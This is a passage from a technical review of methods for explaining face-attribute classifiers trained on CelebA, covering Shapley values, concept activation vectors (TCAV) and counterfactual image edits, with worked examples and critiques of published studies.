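φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of attributes that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the attributes in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Because 39 attributes form about 550 billion sets, researchers estimate the values from a random sample.

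Shapley proved that his method is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions, including completeness and equal shares for interchangeable attributes. But the shares can hide how attributes interact. If makeup alone adds 0.2, youth alone adds 0.1, and the two together add 0.6, the method splits the extra 0.3 equally, giving makeup 0.35 and youth 0.25. Someone who sees only these shares cannot tell that makeup without youth would have added 0.2.

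The formula also does not define v(S). Every face has an age, so anyone applying the method to photographs has to decide what "makeup alone" means.

### Shapley values from edited faces

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, define it with an image-editing network. They trained a small classifier on the Attractive label, which it matched on 78.7% of test pictures. To compute v(S) for a photograph, they keep its attributes in S and take the values of all the others from a second photograph drawn at random. The editing network changes the first photograph accordingly, and the classifier scores the result. Averaging over many random draws gives v(S). They used 5,000 samples for each explanation, which also includes an "unlabelled" share for everything about a picture that the attributes do not cover.

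Averaging the scores over the dataset gives global scores, which add up to roughly the classifier's accuracy above guessing. Gender had the largest global score, and the classifier also relied significantly on age, eyeglasses and blond hair. De Mijolla and colleagues attribute the role of gender to the dataset, where women are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled Attractive. For one young man whom the classifier called unattractive, being male contributed to the prediction, while being young counted against it. His hair colour, smile and eyebrows also affected the prediction.

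The method gave the expected results in two checks. A classifier trained to detect an open mouth should depend on the attribute Mouth Slightly Open, and the method gave that attribute most of the credit. The second check used a hand-written rule that classified simple shapes by the number of white pixels in the top half of the picture. The method credited vertical position and size, and gave almost no credit to shape, orientation or horizontal position.

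Editing the young man's age barely changed the picture to the human eye but strongly affected the classifier. De Mijolla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses a real pattern that people hardly notice, because its output also shifted when they varied the age setting directly. However, those pictures came from the same editing network, so this check cannot rule out that the classifier responded to faint traces of the editing instead of signs of age.

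*Latent SHAP* (2022) also explains an attractiveness classifier through the other 39 attributes, but gets their values from a separate network that predicts them from the picture. *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (2022) replaces the average baseline with a single edited face. In one example, the edited face is older, balder and more male than the original, with less makeup and blond hair. The Shapley values then divide only the difference between the outputs for these two pictures among the attributes.

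### A simple rule near the decision boundary

Contribution scores explain the size of an output, but someone a classifier has rejected may care only about what would reverse the decision. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a simple rule at the boundary where the classifier's decision changes. Their target was "smiling woman", and they used nine attributes: Male, Smiling, Bangs, Pale Skin, Mouth Slightly Open, Young, Blond Hair, Heavy Makeup and Blurry.

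The method first trains a generative model that represents each picture as a code of 100 numbers. To explain a classifier's decision about a picture, it takes a set of 9,000 training pictures and finds the 500 with the opposite decision whose codes are nearest to the original code. It then finds the point where the decision changes on the straight line from the original code to each of these, and keeps the closest point. It generates 500 new codes around that point by varying the nine attributes, turns them into pictures and records the classifier's decisions. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the attributes that predicts these decisions. The weights give the direction of the smallest change that would reverse the original decision.

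Across 30 test pictures, the rule agreed with the classifier on 97.3% of the generated samples. For comparison, the researchers adapted LIME, a popular method that samples around the original picture and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's probabilities. This sum accounted for about a third of the variation in those probabilities (R² = 32.7%).

These percentages measure different things. The 97.3% is the share of yes-or-no verdicts that were correct, and the samples were split almost evenly between yes and no, so a coin toss would score about 50%. An R² measures how closely a formula tracks exact probabilities, and always guessing the average would score 0%. One set of samples also came from around the boundary and the other from around the original picture. The distance to the boundary in the direction each explanation gives can be compared across both methods, and it was nearly the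 same, at 2.0 and 2.1.

Both methods gave large weights to Male and Smiling, as they should for this target. They also showed that the classifier was sensitive to open mouths and blur, a sensitivity that Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider improper. A heat map could not have revealed the effect of blur, since blur has no location. Both methods relied on the same generative model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

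The weights also describe a nearby boundary rather than dividing up the classifier's output, and the classifier can behave quite differently around the original case. In a test on medical records, the number of major blood vessels strongly raised one patient's predicted risk of heart disease according to the boundary rule, but strongly lowered it according to LIME.

### Scores from counterfactual images

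Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, reverse the procedure: they change the verdict first and then measure which attributes changed. They encode a face with a generative model and adjust the code in small steps, each in the direction that moves the classifier's output fastest towards the opposite verdict. If the output starts below 0.5, they continue until it reaches 0.75, and otherwise until it falls to 0.25. Simple attribute predictors, trained on the codes of 10,000 pictures, then score the faces before and after:

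score of attribute a = predicted probability of a after the change − predicted probability of a before it

The global explanation is an average of the scores of 100 faces, with the sign reversed where the change lowered the classifier's output. The top five attributes for Attractive were makeup, lipstick, arched eyebrows, a slender nose and not being overweight. The top five for Young included lower cheekbones, which is hard to interpret because the High Cheekbones label is so unreliable.

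These scores measure what changed in the picture, whether or not the change affected the classifier's prediction, so they are not shares of the prediction and need not add up to it. If the generative model usually adds lipstick when it adds eye makeup, both attributes get high scores even if one of them has no effect on the prediction.

The explanation also depends on which attributes are in the vocabulary. Goldwasser and Hooker left out Male, Young and Smiling to focus on concrete features. Their explanation of Attractive therefore could not include gender, which had the largest score in de Mijolla and colleagues' study. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows may partly stand in for it. When Goldwasser and Hooker applied their scores to a simpler attractiveness classifier, facial hair also entered the top five, and they suspect that this classifier had confused attractiveness with femininity.

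### Two attributes that always occur together

An example from Janzing and colleagues, restated here for makeup and lipstick, shows why closely correlated attributes are a problem. Suppose half of all faces have both makeup and lipstick and the other half have neither. A classifier returns 1 for makeup and 0 otherwise, and never uses lipstick. Its average output is 0.5, so for a face with both attributes, the difference to divide between them is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

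The division depends on how v(S) treats the attributes outside S. Conditional averaging fills them in from faces that share the known attributes. If a face has lipstick, it must also have makeup, so the expected output is 1. Marginal averaging fills them in from all faces, so a face with lipstick has makeup only half the time and the expected output stays at 0.5.

| | Neither known | Makeup known | Lipstick known | Both known | Makeup's share | Lipstick's share |
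|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal answer. They argue that an explanation should report what would happen to the output if someone changed an input, and changing lipstick does not change the output. However, marginal averaging also requires the classifier's output for faces with lipstick but no makeup, which do not exist in this example. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that a model's behaviour on inputs so unlike its training data may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The paper also criticises conditional averaging for requiring an additional model of how the features are related.

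Conditional averaging treats an attribute as important if knowing it helps to predict the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional averaging gave credit to body mass index, even though it was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use this to detect that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded, but the result is misleading as a description of how the model itself works.

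Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they set the features of loan applicants to average values one by one, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model to predict it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model had often used only one gene from a correlated group. They recommend marginal averaging when the goal is to explain the model itself, which is also what faithfulness requires.

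Applying that advice to photographs is harder. In the loan experiment, each feature was a separate input that the researchers could change on its own. A face classifier takes in pixels, so changing only the lipstick requires an editing network. De Mijolla and colleagues use marginal averaging, but if an editing network had learned from CelebA to add eye makeup whenever it adds lipstick, their method would still credit lipstick with the effect of the eye makeup. Distillation has a similar weakness. When two attribute scores rise and fall together, the weighted sum fits equally well however the weight is split between them, so the prior largely determines the split.

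Park and He avoid the editing problem by explaining a model that predicts the Attractive label from the other labels, but they still have to decide how to divide credit among those labels. They caution that their Shapley values depend on the assumptions made about related attributes, and they interpret the values as associations the model has learned, not as the separate effect of each attribute.

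Credit can also be assigned using causal knowledge. If wearing heavy makeup usually leads people to add lipstick, one could credit makeup with the effect of both. This requires a defensible account of what causes what, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the marginal and conditional versions as more practical in many cases.

The most cautious option is to treat the pair as a single attribute, as Goldwasser and Hooker do when they merge Chubby and Double Chin into "overweight". In the example above, makeup and lipstick together receive 0.5 under either kind of averaging. Merging them assumes that nobody needs to know which of the two mattered, which is reasonable for two cosmetics. But both are strongly correlated with Male, and merging all three would leave an auditor unable to tell whether the classifier favours women or makeup.

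## Finding an attribute inside the network

Most contribution scores measure attributes outside the classifier, using labels, a second network or edited pictures. A researcher can also look for an attribute in the classifier's own activations, as a concept direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept directions, which it called concept activation vectors, and a score called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or editing pictures.

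### From pictures to a direction

Finding a direction takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the attribute and pictures that do not. The second group is often a random sample.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record the activations of one layer. A layer with m activations turns each picture into a point in m-dimensional space.
3. Fit a linear separator, the flat boundary that best divides the two groups of points. Researchers call this separator a probe.
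4. Take the boundary's normal, the arrow at right angles to it that points towards the pictures with the attribute, and scale it to length 1. This arrow, v, is the concept direction.

An attribute can be found inside the network even if the classifier never learned to label it. With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms.

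The next quantity is the sensitivity of the target to the direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the remainder of the network, from that layer to the target's score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v raises the score. The TCAV score summarises this over all pictures of a class, such as those labelled "attractive":

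TCAV score = pictures in the class with S(x) > 0 / all pictures in the class

A score near 1 means the direction almost always pushes towards the target, and a score near 0 means it almost always pushes away.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that rises with the redness of the lips and one that rises with how feminine the rest of the face looks. All the collected pictures with lipstick show women, and all those without it show men. The average activations are (4, 5) for the women and (1, 1) for the men. If both groups are equally spread out in every direction, the normal points from the men's average to the women's. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows this direction applied to four pictures of the target class.

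| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the positive values were a thousand times smaller, because the score depends only on the signs. An attribute with a tiny but consistently positive effect can therefore outrank one with a large effect that varies in sign. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes instead.

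Any two groups of pictures produce some direction, even if both are random. To filter out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in the second group. They keep a direction only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a finding that dots mattered for recognising zebras.

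They also tested the method on networks trained with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers whose captions were sometimes wrong. To measure how much each network relied on the captions, they removed them and saw how far accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who judged the same question from heat maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same check would be harder to run on faces, because their attributes can't be isolated from the rest of a picture as easily as a caption can.

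### Three claims about lipstick

A high TCAV score for lipstick seems to show that a classifier uses lipstick. That conclusion combines three claims:

- **The network represents lipstick.** Its activations reveal whether a face is wearing any. A probe that recognises lipstick in new pictures supports this claim.
- **The network uses lipstick.** The output would change if this information changed.
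- **The direction stands for lipstick alone.** It does not also follow gender, makeup or anything else that tends to accompany lipstick.

Sensitivity is good evidence of use only if the direction represents lipstick alone, which the invented direction (0.6, 0.8) does not. A face's lipstick score is the dot product of its activations and the direction. The average woman with lipstick scores 6.4 and the average man without it scores 1.4, so the boundary halfway between them is 3.9. The probe therefore misclassifies a woman without lipstick at (1, 5), who scores 4.6, and a man with lipstick at (4, 1), who scores 3.2. It looks accurate only because the collected pictures include neither kind of face.

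Suppose that a classifier's output is the second activation, so it ignores the lips. Its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture, so the sensitivity is always 0.8. Lipstick therefore gets the maximum TCAV score of 1, even though the classifier does not use it. The same could happen with an attractiveness classifier that relies on gender, as de Mijolla and colleagues' classifier did.

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, examined a lipstick direction in a network trained on CelebA to classify gender, which it did with 98.6% accuracy. They fitted probes for other attributes to the network's activations. To see which parts of a picture a probe responded to, they moved a black patch across the picture and recorded how the probe's score changed. For lipstick, the resulting maps reliably marked the lips. Lucieri and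 colleagues still think it quite likely that the network had learned a more abstract distinction between female and male lips. The maps cannot show which it had learned, because both would be located at the lips. They also do not show whether the gender output depends on the lipstick direction.

The facial-hair directions were less specific. The map for sideburns only ever marked beards in general, and the maps rarely distinguished goatees from moustaches. The probes for facial hair were still more than 80% accurate. Separating styles of beard helps little in classifying faces as male or female, so the network may never have represented sideburns separately.

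In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of artificial shapes to study such cases. They trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. One of its classes, "striped triangles", depended only on stripes and shape. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, whatever their colour, so it probably did not rely on red. Red still received a high TCAV score, though it did not when the network was trained on pictures with no link between colour and shape. Perfect accuracy does not quite prove that red had no influence, since the network could have scored a red triangle slightly higher than a blue one.

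Directions for CelebA's attributes overlap in a similar way. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to detect blond hair and found a direction for each of the 40 attributes. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Directions for attributes associated with women formed one block, and those for attributes associated with men formed another. Smiling, High Cheekbones and Mouth Slightly Open, whose labels also overlap, had very similar directions. In heat maps for the blond-hair direction, a necktie counted as evidence against blond hair.

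The researchers also added the necktie direction to the latent codes of a generative model. The edited faces gained a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. Park and He report that the necktie label has a correlation of 0.330 with the Male label but only 0.060 to 0.103 with the facial-hair labels. The moustache therefore probably appeared because the edit made the faces more male overall.

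Choosing different counterexamples can help. In the invented example, comparing women with lipstick at (4, 5) to women without it at (1, 5) gives the direction (1, 0). The classifier that ignores lips now has a sensitivity of 0 for every picture, as it should. Kim and colleagues' relative directions similarly separate two chosen groups, rather than one group from random pictures. In CelebA, however, women with lipstick also tend to wear heavy makeup, so a direction found this way might mostly reflect heavy makeup.

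Changing the counterexamples can also create new problems. In a test on skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for medical features were inaccurate when random pictures served as counterexamples. Accuracy improved when they instead used pictures labelled as lacking the feature. But the directions for regular and irregular blood vessels, which have opposite meanings, were now more similar than almost any other pair. They concluded that neither set of directions could produce meaningful scores.

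### Accurate probes that follow the wrong thing

Researchers often treat a probe's accuracy as proof that its direction has the intended meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption on 148 kinds of object, using a standard network trained on ImageNet. For each object, such as a horse, they followed this procedure:

1. Train a probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without one.
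2. Run the probe on further pictures without horses until it has wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 new pictures with horses and 100 without.

The second probe was trained without any pictures of horses. Such probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that accompany the object, such as pasture around horses.

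Part of that similarity is built into the procedure, because the first probe selected the pictures used to train the second. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The odd appearance of the composite pictures may explain some of the drop, but accuracy so close to guessing suggests that the probes had relied mostly on the background. Only 16% of the evidence in favour of an object came from inside its outline.

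Both tests used objects and scenes, not faces. The background test would also miss the problem with lipstick, because the misleading evidence is in the rest of the face. A comparable test would use photos of women without lipstick and men with it.

Good predictions do not validate a direction either. *Concept bottleneck models* turn activations into concept scores, then predict the target from those scores alone. In tests on birds, everyday objects and artificial shapes, reported in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), models built on random directions predicted about as well as standard ones with a similar number of concepts. With enough directions, even random ones preserve most of the information in the activations.

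Correlations in the pictures used to explain a classifier can make an attribute seem important even if it never appeared in the training pictures. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain microscope artefact, then examined it with pictures in which they had added the artefact to some of the melanomas. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's importance as measured by a probe rose to as much as 12% of the total. With their own method, ICON, it stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

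ICON scores all concepts and the target together by calculating how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. It assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. It also measures how much variation remains unexplained, which can be a sign that the vocabulary may be incomplete. The rule for shared variation suits the artefact because the classifier did not use it. If a face classifier used both lipstick and gender, the rule could understate the contribution of the weaker one.

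### Directions that change with the pictures

Each new random sample of counterexamples gives a slightly different direction. A researcher might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach different conclusions about the same classifier. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) derived how this variation depends on N, the number of random counterexamples, when the pictures with the attribute stay the same. The variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many counterexamples reduces it by a factor of ten. The variance of any single picture's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate.

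In most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling or barely fell as N grew. They attribute this to borderline pictures, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose a picture in the earlier example has the gradient (4, −3). With v = (0.6, 0.8), its sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A direction of roughly (0.61, 0.79) makes it 0.07, and one of roughly (0.59, 0.81) makes it −0.07. This tiny change switches the picture from counting fully to not counting at all. If the sensitivity is exactly zero for the direction that large samples approach, adding more random pictures never settles its sign.

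Averaging the scores from s independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the pattern on object photographs, tabular data, text and models that combine images with text, but not on face classifiers. Their mathematics also leaves out the variation that comes from choosing which pictures show the attribute. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats both groups of pictures as random samples, which is closer to what happens when someone draws a few hundred lipstick pictures from CelebA.

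A stable direction can still represent the wrong thing. Using more random pictures from CelebA would make the lipstick direction more stable, but it would represent a mixture of lipstick and femininity.

Changing the whole dataset has a much larger effect than drawing a new sample. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found directions for 32 concepts in one scene-classification network, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs. The probes worked well with both collections, on average scoring a picture with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, and unrelated directions would also be near 0. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

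This is possible because a layer has so many dimensions that very different boundaries can separate the same kind of object. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections determine which boundary a probe finds. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the pictures in one collection and 0.5% in the other. Nobody in these studies repeated the comparison with faces, so it is unknown how closely a lipstick direction from CelebA would match one from another face dataset.

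The result can also depend on the choice of layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the direction for a cross shape counted towards a class in one layer and against it in the next, although the probes in every layer were more than 93% accurate. Complete disagreement between layers was uncommon, but 14% of the concept-class pairs they tested on ImageNet showed substantial disagreement.

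### Recommendations for using concept directions

| Study | Recommendation | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Repeat with many random samples and discard directions whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5 | Objects and eye scans |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Use labelled pictures that resemble the classifier's training data, and no more than 32 concepts, all easy to learn | Scenes and birds |
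| Nicolson and colleagues | Use several layers, compare the directions of related concepts, and check whether a direction depends on position in the picture | Artificial shapes, objects and skin lesions |
| Erogullari and colleagues | Fit all directions together and penalise overlap | CelebA faces and artificial birds |
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | Test with changed backgrounds, ignore position when fitting the probe, and use outlines of the object where available | Objects |
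| Wenkmann and Garreau | For a stable direction, subtract the group averages and use many random pictures; for a stable TCAV score, average several smaller runs | Objects, tables, text and image-text models |
| Rane and colleagues | Score all concepts and the target together | Artificial images, skin lesions and brain scans |

Only Erogullari and colleagues tested their remedy on faces. They minimise

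L = L_fit + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_fit measures how poorly the directions match the labels. Each row of C is one direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, and I is what it would contain if all the directions were at right angles. The number α sets the weight of the penalty. With moderate values, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and on average still separated the pictures about as well. Individual attributes fared differently: Pale Skin became easier to separate, while Young lost the most. With very large values, separation became much worse for the attributes as a whole. The corrected necktie direction added a necktie to a face with fewer other changes.

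Making the directions perpendicular does not guarantee that each one represents the intended attribute, however. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out, most pairs of directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a set of meaningless directions could pass the same test. A network may also represent lipstick and femininity in overlapping ways, in which case separating them misdescribes the network.

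For faces, two of the recommendations conflict. If the labelled pictures resemble a CelebA classifier's training data, they have the same strong correlation between Wearing Lipstick and Male, and Rane and colleagues found that such correlations can make an attribute look important when the classifier doesn't use it. A balanced set, with lipstick equally common among men and women, avoids this problem but no longer resembles the training data. A workable compromise is to take the pictures from CelebA, choose counterexamples of the same gender and with similar makeup, and report the probe's accuracy separately for women and men. If the probe cannot separate women with lipstick from women without it, a high TCAV score is not evidence that the classifier uses lipstick.

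## Changing an attribute in the picture

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a picture, made to see whether the classifier's output changes. Both versions go through the same classifier, and a person can compare them side by side to see what the edit did. A step along a concept direction is harder to check because it changes numbers inside the classifier, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers whether they now represent lipstick or femininity.

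Researchers use counterfactual images to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether changing a chosen attribute would change the output, for example, whether the output would change if this woman wore no makeup. Researchers make this edit without using the classifier, and the output may stay the same. The second question is what the smallest change is that would flip the output. A program searches for that change, usually guided by the classifier, and someone then has to work out which attributes it altered. Such a search almost always succeeds, so its success is not evidence about any particular attribute.

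### Changing a named attribute

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, tested how makeup, facial hair and other attributes affect a network trained on CelebA to detect smiles. The network matched the Smiling label on 89.3% of test pictures. A goatee or lipstick should make no difference to whether someone is smiling, so an effect points to a possible bias. The method has three steps:

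1. Train a generator, G, and an encoder, E, as described earlier. Here a code z is a list of 128 random numbers. Each generated face comes with its true code, so training E only has to reduce the distance between z and E(G(z)).
2. For each attribute, encode 800 photographs labelled "yes" and 800 labelled "no". Fit a linear separator to 80% of the codes and test it on the rest. Its normal, scaled to length 1, is the attribute direction d, the counterpart of a concept direction among the generator's codes.
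3. Generate a face from a random code, G(z), and an altered face, G(z + d), and run the classifier on both.

Subtracting d removes the attribute, and adding a fraction of d adds a little of it. Both faces in a pair come from the generator, so flaws that it adds to every picture largely cancel out.

Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so a direction found from unselected pictures might add a smile along with the makeup. A change in the classifier's output would then be correct. To prevent this, Denton and colleagues made smiling faces equally common among the pictures with and without each attribute. They also balanced the Male label, hoping to separate makeup and facial hair from other differences between men's and women's faces. They did not edit the Male attribute itself, for ethical reasons.

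The first measure is the average change in f, the classifier's probability of a smile:

S(d) = average over z of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

Denton and colleagues also report two flip rates, because an average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out, and the average can be large without any decision changing. The first is the share of faces classified as "smiling" that become "not smiling" after the edit, and the second is the share that change in the opposite direction.

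| Direction added | "Not smiling" to "smiling" | "Smiling" to "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy Makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No Beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| 5 o'Clock Shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Edits along the lipstick direction changed the classifier's decision to "smiling" far more often than to "not smiling". Edits that merely disturbed the pictures would probably have done both about equally often. The average output also rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the step.

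Denton and colleagues also checked that the classifier did not behave erratically on generated faces. They took faces that it had classified as smiling and generated new ones from codes on the lines between them. The classifier called 98% of the new faces smiling, and the result was the same for faces classified as not smiling. Isolated quirks are therefore unlikely to explain flip rates of 12% or 16%. But codes between two smiling faces may lie well away from the decision boundary, where few flips would occur. Steps of length 1 in random directions would be a closer comparison.

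The classifier's errors on real photographs agree with the edits for heavy makeup and goatees. It wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. It missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on faces without one. The evidence on age is less clear. Adding the Young direction changed the prediction to "not smiling" for 7.0% of smiling faces, yet the classifier missed fewer smiles on real faces labelled Young (6.5%) than on the others (8.2%). Younger and older celebrities differ in other ways too, so this does not refute the result for edited faces, but it is a reason for caution.

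The main weakness is that the directions did not isolate their attributes. Despite the balancing, moving along the makeup direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The generator had few examples from which to learn to separate these attributes, since the label shares and correlation given earlier imply that only about 220 of CelebA's 202,599 pictures have both the Male and Heavy Makeup labels. The 12.4% of unsmiling faces that flipped with added makeup may therefore have flipped partly because they lost facial hair. The makeup and goatee rows may even measure much the same effect in opposite directions.

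The High Cheekbones direction visibly changed the shape of the mouth, so Denton and colleagues concluded that it gave no meaningful evidence of bias. This fits the earlier evidence that the label largely records smiling. Several other directions, including Young and Heavy Makeup, flipped the classifier's decision while the expression looked almost unchanged. Denton and colleagues recommend using human raters to help separate the classifier's biases from those of the generator and the labels.

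### Searching for the smallest change

A search for the smallest change usually minimises a sum of two terms, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write as

L(x′) = λ · L_pred(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the edited one, and y′ is the desired output. The first term is large when the classifier's output is far from y′, the second measures how much x′ differs from x, and λ sets the balance between them.

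If the search can change pixels freely, it tends to find an adversarial example, which is a picture with tiny alterations that flip the output but are invisible to people. Such a picture satisfies the formula but doesn't show which attribute mattered. Most methods therefore restrict the search to pictures that a generative model can produce.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, express the result in terms of attributes. Their method, CEM-MAF, explains a classifier that sorts faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. It gives two kinds of explanation. A pertinent negative is an absent attribute whose addition would change the class. A pertinent positive is a small part of the picture that is enough on its own for the classifier to assign the same class.

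The method finds pertinent negatives by searching the codes of a face generator while separate detectors score 11 attributes, such as bangs and heavy makeup. The search rewards a change of class and penalises lowering any attribute's score, high attribute scores overall, and distance from the original pixels and from the original code. Luss and colleagues use the first penalty to define "adding" something to a colour photograph, where defining it as making pixels brighter would be meaningless. This penalty discourages removals but does not forbid them, and the edit that changed one woman's classification to male also removed her bangs.

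The added attribute was high cheekbones for one unsmiling face and an oval face for a young smiling woman. In the method, the oval face counts as a reason she was not classified as old. But the oval-face detector was right on only 63.7% of 1,000 test pictures, compared with an average of 50% for a coin toss, and the Oval Face labels are among the least consistent in CelebA, so it is hard to know how the shape of her face changed, if it changed at all.

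Which change is smallest also depends on how one measures distance. For a young smiling man, a search that considered only the distance between codes added makeup, bangs and brown hair, and the classifier returned "old, female, smiling". When Luss and colleagues favoured changing few attributes, the search added only one attribute, and the classifier returned "young, male, not smiling". The two searches gave different explanations for the same photograph and classifier, one about age and gender and the other about expression.

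To find pertinent positives, CEM-MAF divides the photograph into 200 patches and keeps as few as it can while preserving the class, 16 on average. LIME selected 75 patches and Grad-CAM about 18, but their selections preserved the class only 30% of the time. The comparison favours CEM-MAF because it keeps adding patches until the original class returns. A face with more than 90% of its patches missing is also unlike the faces in ordinary photographs, so the result may be weak evidence of how the classifier treats whole faces.

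Luss and colleagues surveyed 200 people, who found the explanations useful mainly because of the pertinent negatives, although the advantage over heat maps was slight. The survey measured how well people felt they understood the system, not whether the explanations were correct.

Another way to limit the search is to control which parts of the face can change. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues divide a portrait into regions such as hair, skin and mouth, each with its own code. The search adjusts these codes, and a user can restrict the changes to chosen regions. Because the layout stays fixed, the method can recolour hair or wrinkle skin but can't add a hat. When the distance penalty was removed, the share of edited faces that a recognition network still matched to the original person fell from 96.0% to 37.0% for the age classifier.

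Jacob and colleagues also tested the method on three age classifiers whose behaviour they partly knew, because they had trained each one on only the top, middle or bottom of the picture, with the rest masked out. The search changed hats and hair more for the top classifier than for the other two. It changed noses, glasses and eyes most for the middle classifier, and necks and necklaces most for the bottom one. The edits evidently depended on the classifier and did not just show ageing in general. However, the test only concerned regions, so it does not show that the method would identify the right attribute within a region.

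### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from pictures. Noise is added to a picture x according to the formula

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. To edit a photograph, a program adds enough noise to blur the details but not the overall layout. It then removes the noise step by step. At each step, it also shifts the picture against the gradient of a loss, which lowers the loss as fast as possible. In DiME, published in 2022, the loss combines three terms: how far the classifier is from the desired output, how different the picture looks to a separate network, and how much the pixels have changed.

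The classifier learned from clean photographs and may respond unpredictably to noisy ones. DiME therefore removes all the remaining noise at every step of the edit, just to give the classifier a clean picture. An edit that starts at step 60 thus needs about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. Oueslati and colleagues give a similar figure of around 1,800.

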